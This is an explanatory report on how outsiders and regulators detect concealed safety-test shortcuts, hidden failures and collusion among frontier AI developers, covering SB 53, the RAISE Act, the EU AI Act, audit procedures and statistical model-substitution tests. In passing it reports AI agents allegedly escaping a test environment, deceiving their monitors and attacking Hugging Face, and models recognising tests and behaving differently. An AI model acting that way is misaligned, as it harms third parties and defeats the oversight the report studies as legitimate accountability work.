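# Detecting concealed safety violations and coordination among AI developers

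## What developers can conceal, and which duties make concealment unlawful

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers test a model before release to learn whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or act outside its operators' control. They run most of these tests and write up the results themselves, so regulators, customers and the public mostly know only what the companies choose to publish. A developer can therefore claim to have run a test it skipped, withhold a bad result, or privately agree with a rival on how much safety work each will do. Such conduct is unlawful only if it breaches a duty the developer had at the time, and it may be discovered too late for anyone to act on it.

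Outsiders rely mainly on two documents, the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework states which dangers a developer tests for and what safeguards each result requires. In it, the developer might promise, for instance, that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen will not go on sale until certain filters are in place. A system card, released with a particular model, describes its tests, results and safeguards, and is the developer's own account of how it kept those promises. Outsiders can seldom check that account directly, because developers keep many test questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers, often test versions with the safeguards switched off, and never release some models outside the company.

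California built its 2025 law on frontier AI around this dependence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

### Three kinds of conduct

A testing shortcut is a safety test that the developer skipped, shortened, ran on a different version of the model or reported selectively, without disclosing it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a bioweapons test on the finished model. A week before launch, the team has results only for an earlier version, and it publishes them in the system card as results for the finished model. If the team had disclosed that the results came from an earlier version, readers might still have thought the testing too limited,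 but the developer would not have concealed anything.

A hidden failure is one that the developer knows about and keeps to itself, such as a failed test or an AI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) getting into another company's servers.

Concealment requires knowledge, which can be hard to establish, as California's suit against OpenAI illustrates. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, yet "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had already got out. Seeing the signs and keeping quiet would be concealment, whereas missing them would be poor monitoring,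 which may be just as dangerous. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such activity, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major lab has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

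Covert coordination is an undisclosed agreement or understanding between competing developers about how they will act. For example, the heads of safety at two companies might agree by phone that neither company will run an expensive month-long test before its autumn launch. Each company could have made that choice alone, but agreeing on it with a competitor exposes them both to legal risk.

### California's SB 53

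California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

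In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must do the following:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish, with each new or substantially modified model it releases, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results (a system card will do);
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
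- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days of discovering them;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class.

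The developer that ran the bioweapons test on the wrong version would probably violate SB 53 twice, by departing from its framework and by misdescribing in the system card what it had done. Its best defence to the second violation is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception might cover an honest mix-up of model versions, but it would not cover a decision to leave out the version number.

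The framework duty is weak when a developer's framework promises little. A developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside evaluators and internal use, but the statute sets no standard for any of them. A California State Assembly analysis made the same point about the July 2025 draft, which required developers only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. An investigator therefore has to establish which version was in force on the day of the test, which may not be the one on the website.

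The reporting duty is narrower still. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some incident categories to cases of actual harm, add the good-faith exception, and lower the maximum penalty from $10 million. Within a year, these changes left the Hugging Face attack outside the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first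 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, was asking the state to strengthen it.

SB 53 bars all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk and requires them to report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that lies about the catastrophic risks of its frontier model therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

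### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026 and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. The definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's. The penalties rise faster, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and developers get 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, which gives a regulator slightly more to enforce. Private parties cannot sue under the act. Illinois has a similar framework, as Ziosi notes. Congress could override all of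 these state laws, and the White House was urging it to do so in March 2026, as Cooley reported.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes testing itself compulsory. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Skipping the evaluation is therefore a violation even if the company never promised one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information. However, most of the evidence goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

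### General law on deception and on cartels

Older laws against deceptive business practices apply regardless of the model's size. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices nationally. The EU has similar consumer-protection rules, as does the United Kingdom, which has no frontier AI statute. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General sued OpenAI under that law and public nuisance law; the complaint's caption cites both but not SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports his central allegation of deception, that OpenAI promised safety and security while training models that deceived their monitors and attacked third parties. IBTimes UK reported that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of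 $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The total could be large because a court may find a great many violations.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fortune, 2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over the chatbot. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, the Associated Press reported. Private groups can also sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asks a San Francisco court for an injunction.

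The AI statutes don't cover covert coordination, but competition law does, chiefly through section 1 of the US Sherman Act, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the UK's Competition Act 1998. All three require an agreement or some lesser form of concerted conduct, so two developers who independently drop the same test have not colluded. The agreement doesn't have to concern prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement to limit safety testing looks similar. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover in the EU and the UK. Some cooperation on safety is lawful, and openly publishing a joint testing standard is very different from coordinating in private.

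### What no law forbids

A developer with no duty to test or disclose may lawfully stay silent, which lets developers in the United States withhold a good deal. A company below the computing threshold has no duty to provide a system card. A large developer whose framework doesn't mention a particular danger may skip the test for it, and if it runs the test anyway, it may often withhold an unfavorable result. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. It requires the large developer to state how far third-party evaluators took part, but the developer may report that they had no involvement.

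In consumer cases such as *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), California courts have asked whether an omission contradicts a statement the company made or concerns a fact it had a duty to reveal. A developer that advertises thorough cyber testing but leaves out the test its model failed risks liability on the first ground, while one that never mentioned cyber testing probably does not. This gives developers a reason to be vague. An investigator who finds that a developer hid something damaging should identify the statement it contradicts or the duty it breaches before calling it a violation.

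### How a concealed fact can become known

Outsiders can discover some concealed facts without the developer's help. They can compare published documents and find, for example, that a system card never mentions a test the developer promised in its framework. Independent researchers can also test the released model and may find that it easily does something the system card listed as beyond its abilities. The remaining facts exist only inside the company, in test logs, messages and employees' memories.

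| Conduct | In published documents | By testing the released model | Only from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing shortcut | A promised test is missing, or its date precedes the final version | Abilities or weaknesses that the reported tests should have caught | Logs showing which version the team tested, and which runs it discarded |
| Hidden failure | A victim's announcement or a quiet correction | A safeguard that fails although the card calls it effective | Incident tickets, monitoring alerts, failed results for unreleased models |
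| Covert coordination | Matching policy changes at matching times, which prove little | Almost nothing | Messages, meeting notes, a participant's confession |

Most of the proof is inside the developer. If a model fails when an outsider tests it, that shows something is wrong with the developer's testing or report, but not whether anyone knew. Regulators see a little more than the public does, because developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state, and these are exempt from California's public-records law. Internal evidence can also disappear. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the full version for five years, but the statute has no such rule for raw test logs.

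### When the clock starts

A regulator can prove a violation and still lose because it acted too late. In a hypothetical example, a builder promises a waterproof layer under a bathroom floor, but leaves it out in March 2020 and tiles over the gap. The owner has a limitation period of four years in which to sue. Her claim accrues, meaning that it comes into existence and the limitation period starts, on the day of the bad work. By default, it therefore expires in March 2024. The ceiling below collapses in June 2025, more than a year after that deadline.

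A discovery rule would save her claim, because the time limit would run from when she found the fault or should have found it. If nothing showed before the collapse, she has until June 2029 to sue. But suppose a damp patch appeared in May 2023 and she painted over it. A reasonable owner would have called a plumber, so the law treats her as knowing what the plumber would have told her. This is called constructive knowledge, and it moves the deadline up to about May 2027.

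Tolling pauses a limitation period that has already started. Suppose there is no discovery rule, and the builder visited in May 2023, three years and two months into the period, recognised the leak and insisted it was condensation. If a court tolls the period because of his lie and it resumes in June 2025 with ten months left, she must sue by April 2026. A long stop overrides all of these rules. If it falls ten years after the work, her claim expires in March 2030 even if the ceiling doesn't give way until 2031.

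Regulators can be in the owner's position. An agency knows a fact once its officials have read the report or heard the witness. Where a discovery rule applies to the agency, the law may also treat it as knowing whatever it would have found with reasonable diligence, so it matters how the fact could have been found. Anyone can notice that a test is missing from a public system card as soon as the card is published. A weakness that only skilled testing reveals is harder to call obvious, and outsiders have no sign of a private conversation between two executives until someone discloses it. SB 53 sets no limitation period of its own, so general rules apply. It also leaves open whether the Attorney General counts as knowing what is in the Office of Emergency Services' files.

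Such a dispute could arise in the OpenAI case. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says the full scope remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information. If another incident from 2026 surfaces years from now, OpenAI could argue that the office had every reason to look for it at the time, and the office could reply that it had sent OpenAI detailed questions.

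## Checking published safety claims against a developer's own commitments

An investigator who compares a developer's safety framework with its system cards can find missing tests, late reports and absent safeguards without the developer's permission or any technical equipment. But this method only works for commitments specific enough to violate, and it relies on what the developer chose to write down.

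### The procedure

1. Archive every version of the framework. Save the document itself as well as the web page around it, with the date and a hash (a code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single character). ConductAtlas (2026), an online archive, holds two versions of an OpenAI web page about one of its frameworks, from 2 and 4 September 2026. Their hashes differ, but only because OpenAI had changed the related articles on the page. The framework was the same.

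2. Turn each promise into a statement that can be true or false. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Outsiders can't measure "sufficiently", but they can ask whether OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made that finding before release. If a promise has two plausible readings, write both down before opening the system card, so that the results don't influence the choice.

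3. List the evidence the system card offers for each statement. Separate results, which come with a method and a score, from assurances that the company did enough.

4. Date the test, the model version tested and the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model, shows why. Red-teamers (people who try to defeat a safeguard) spent 3,526 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards, but they worked with earlier models, between December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI discloses this and argues that the newer model probably wouldn't change the results much. A reader may find the test inadequate, but OpenAI didn't conceal its limits.

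5. Record gaps, late documents and changed wording, including small ones. In the same card, OpenAI reports running only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking test, because of infrastructure problems. It also credits an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with solving a scenario that the model failed according to the card's own table. The overall pass rates agree with the table, so the sentence is probably a slip.

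6. Put the gap to the developer. Ask which version it tested, on what date and who approved the result, because a general question invites a general assurance. Then report the answer prominently. Fortune revised its first article on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation to move OpenAI's denial higher and to make clear in the headline that the company disputed the claim.

7. Refer the gap to the enforcer, which for SB 53 is the California Attorney General and for the EU's AI Act is the AI Office. Send the archived framework, the relevant passage of the card and the developer's reply, and keep inferences separate from what the documents show. A dated referral also proves when the regulator learned of the gap, which may later affect a limitation period.

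### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any launch. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. In one of them, Cyber Range, a model has to break into a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

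A High rating calls for safeguards against misuse, in which customers use the model for attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to verify their identity. The dispute is about misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's response.

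In a note in the system card, OpenAI had already conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that a High cyber rating alone triggers these safeguards for internal use. It wrote that it had meant the safeguards to be necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions.

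Applying the procedure to the framework and the card gives the following worksheet:

| Statement to test | Evidence in the system card | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's advisers found the misuse risks sufficiently minimised | The Safety Advisory Group made that finding; red-teamers and two government institutes tested the model or its safeguards | Supported, though much of the testing used earlier models |
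| OpenAI had adequate misalignment safeguards for internal use | OpenAI monitored internal use, but only after the fact | Not met, if the framework required them |
| The model lacked long-range autonomy | OpenAI relied on proxy tests and had no robust one | Unproven |

The middle row is the most damaging. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its monitoring did not happen in real time and so would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI came close to admitting it lacked them. The allegation therefore depends mostly on what the framework meant.

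OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to manage a long campaign of sabotage. However, the company published the clarification in the same card that relied on it, and earlier evidence favours the Midas Project. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a commentary called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating. It qualified this with "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

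Other readers were more critical of OpenAI after the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Two AI safety commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

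Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such ability on proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

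The card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges when the security firm Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both, its commitments would probably have required the extra safeguards, even as OpenAI interpreted them.

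The Midas Project has the stronger argument on this evidence, but a court could reasonably disagree. This method most often produces false accusations when an investigator treats an ambiguous promise as a broken one. Investigators can avoid this by testing the developer's conduct against every plausible reading of the promise and alleging a clear breach only if the conduct fails all of them. If it fails only one, they should say so in the referral and explain why that reading is better. This case is also a poor example of concealment, because the critics found their main evidence in OpenAI's own card. That openness might help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements.

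California has taken no public action on the allegation. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. IBTimes UK reported that the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and OpenAI said it would provide information about the Hugging Face incident. The state's November lawsuit concerns that attack and relies on older laws, so it is unlikely to settle what the Preparedness Framework required in February.

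### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September 2026. OpenAI had by then published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said explained how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the promise at issue, which was to assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category.

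The system cards for the next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) contain no tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It did publish evaluations of these models under that framework, but according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

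The tiers are clearly missing from the cards. But a promise to assign a tier isn't necessarily a promise to publish it, and OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally. An investigator should therefore ask for the dated assessments. SB 53 separately requires a published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, so leaving out loss of control could be a violation even if OpenAI did assign the tiers.

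### GPT-4o and the limits of a complete document

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported, citing people inside the company, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the launch.

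A careful reader of the card could have recorded that it was late, but couldn't have confirmed the alleged compression of testing, because one week and three months of testing can produce the same table of scores. A system card shows which results the developer reported, but not how long the work took, how many problems the team had no time to pursue, or whether anyone ran the test as described. The investigator should mark such a result as "reported" on the worksheet until test logs, staff calendars or the original testing plan confirm it.

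Those records stay inside the company, which is why the GPT-4o allegation came from employees. An early version of SB 53 would have given third-party auditors access to them, but legislators removed the audits shortly before the bill passed. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* concluded in September 2025 that catching violations would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows how hard it is to reconstruct internal decisions from outside. The Florida Attorney General alleges that both ignored safety warnings, a broader claim than the 2024 allegation about one model's tests. The suit has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

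In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims a party believes but hasn't yet confirmed first-hand. Its account of Altman's alleged disregard for safety draws on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than 100 people. Press reports can justify opening a case, but the state will need OpenAI's records or witnesses to prove what happened inside the company. OpenAI's reply to the state lawsuits over ChatGPT, as the Associated Press reported it, doesn't address how long the company tested GPT-4o.

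### What wider comparisons have found

The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. It describes individual cases rather than scoring companies. The group also advocates stricter rules, so its entries are best read as allegations with the evidence attached. Gallagher sets out its main findings.

The clearest case involves xAI, which in August 2025 published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The threshold as Gallagher describes it has no such exception, so this looks like a breach of a definite promise. It could not have violated SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking,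 scored 49%. A result that close to a limit is a good reason to ask how many times the developer ran the test and whether it changed the method.

Google's case depends on which model the company was running. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations before launch.

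A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's term for a system card). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing makes that plausible, but only Google's deployment records could confirm it. The jump in performance alone suggests that the framework called for new evaluations. Google says it did them, but it is unclear whether it also had to publish them.

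Before alleging that a developer broke SB 53, an investigator has to establish which document the developer adopted to comply with it. Anthropic, for example, has published two relevant documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was a detailed set of commitments to add safeguards or pause when a model became dangerous enough. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the central commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. A false claim to have followed that policy might still be deceptive under consumer law.

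Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. That suggests looking most closely at the tests a developer uses to conclude that its model falls below a threshold, as in the autonomy judgement in the GPT-5.3-Codex case.

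Late and missing cards are easier to count, but developers can dispute whether a card was due. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and gave GPT-4o as a past example. The GPT-4o card had been almost three months late by that standard. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental version and published its model card about three weeks later. Anyone counting violations therefore first has to define "frontier", "experimental" and "with".

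The most direct scored comparison is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which graded 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Because the study used only public evidence, a zero may mean that a company protects its weights badly or that it has not said how it protects them.

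## Testing a released model for signs of undisclosed shortcuts

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it and compare their results with those in the system card. If the outsiders' results are worse, the developer may have tested a different version, published only its best run, trained the model on the test questions or understated how often it fails. Outsiders can check for each of these shortcuts, but honest developers will sometimes fail the checks too.

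### The Volkswagen precedent

US regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly on laboratory tests, in which a car follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers. In 2013, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. The engineers published their findings in May 2014.

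Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the exhaust controls fully only during that test. The engineers found the excess emissions without seeing the software. They measured the cars that customers bought, in ordinary use, against the official test's limit, and compared them with another maker's car. Someone testing an AI model should copy this method as far as possible, by using the version on sale, prompts like those of real customers, the developer's own measure of failure and a second model as a control.

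Like Volkswagen's cars, AI models can sometimes recognise tests, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well in use, but failing one is no weaker as evidence of a problem. If a model behaves differently in tests and in use, it is also harder to blame the developer. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat, whereas an AI developer may neither intend the difference nor know about it.

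### Whether the model on sale is the model tested

Language models vary their answers, so a reply that differs from one in the system card proves nothing. An investigator has to collect many answers from the model on sale and many from a reference copy, then ask whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted it to language models. It has four steps:

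1. Collect the answers. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to both sources. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia and about ten answers to each, with a maximum of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer.

2. State the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that nothing is wrong. Here, it is that both sources give any answer y to any prompt x with the same probability, or P(y|x) = Q(y|x).

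3. Compute a test statistic, a single number for how far apart the two sets are. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the version that worked best, they counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. If A is the average count for pairs within the reference set, B for pairs within the suspect set and C for pairs across the two, then MMD = A + B − 2C. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources at only nine. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources were the same model, C would also be about 12 and the MMD about zero.

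4. Find out how large the statistic gets by chance. One way is to pool all the answers for each prompt, deal them at random into two new sets and recompute the MMD, 1,000 times over. If fewer than 5% of the random deals give a value as large as the real one, reject the null hypothesis.

With a 5% threshold, an honest provider will fail about one audit in 20. The test's power, which is the probability of catching a real difference, also depends on how different the two models are and how many answers the auditor collects.

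Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked or quantised models (quantised models are stored at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run). Using a stricter 1% threshold, they audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released. Chance alone would account for fewer than one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. But the 11 failures don't show that anyone swapped a model, because lower precision or a wrongly implemented setting would also change the answers.

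*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider might evade detection. With smaller models, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, even when the quantised model gave every answer. With larger models, the researchers mixed altered and genuine answers. When the altered model supplied only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no higher than the rate at which the test would wrongly flag an honest provider.

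If a provider replaces a fraction λ of its answers, the MMD shrinks to λ² times its value when every answer is replaced, so replacing a fifth of the answers leaves only a twenty-fifth of the signal. Cai and colleagues also warned of false alarms, since the same model can give measurably different answers when reputable companies run it on different software.

Researchers have since improved on both counts. In *API-TAIL*, a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer was. They adjusted for differences that affect all the answers together, such as a provider's randomness setting, and counted the answers that still looked unusual. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, they had at least a 69% chance of catching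 a provider that substituted 10% of its answers, using 200 requests.

Of the other three combinations, the one most relevant to shortcuts in testing used the previous release of the same model as the substitute, served from its developer's own platform. Mei and colleagues caught this substitute at most 7% of the time on long answers with default settings, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. The difference is similarly small when a developer tests an early version of a model and releases a slightly later one. The method also needs the model's weights, which most frontier developers don't release.

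Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested models without using their weights. They asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, for example, because each model tends to pick different options. They put five such questions 50 times each to 16 models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the four models they studied more closely, they correctly told a service running the claimed model from one running a substitute more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents. But the test can detect a change without identifying what changed. When they kept the model the same and changed only its instructions, for example by asking for answers in a particular format, one DeepSeek model failed at least 99% of its audits.

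*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions at the edge of what each model knows, and reported catching all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejecting none of the 16 honest controls. Sixteen controls is a small sample, however. A test that wrongly rejects 17% of honest services would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 16.

All of these tests need a trustworthy reference copy of the model. An auditor can download one for an open model such as Llama, but for a closed model, only the developer has a copy of the version it tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat"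 several times without changing the name.

An outsider can partly make up for this by saving a few hundred answers on release day and comparing later answers with them. This will show whether the developer changed the model without saying so, though not whether it tested the version it released. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model shifts the answers. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the model's output. A government institute that tests a model before release is better placed than any outsider, because it could save answers from the version it tested and compare them with the released product's.

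Investigators should also buy access directly from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 services from unofficial resellers and found that 11 did not match the model they advertised. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. An investigator who used one of these resellers might have accused Google of something the reseller did. When a service's answers match a different model, the paper treats this as support for a substitution, but not as proof of it or of anyone's intent.

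Terms of service may also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use. Researchers also know little about which changes these methods miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied whether outsiders can reliably detect a change to a model's hidden instructions or to the filters around it. Those filters are often the safeguards that a system card describes.

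### Whether the developer reported only its best result

A developer can mislead people with a genuine score by running a test many times and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A handful of companies could test several variants privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want, and Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

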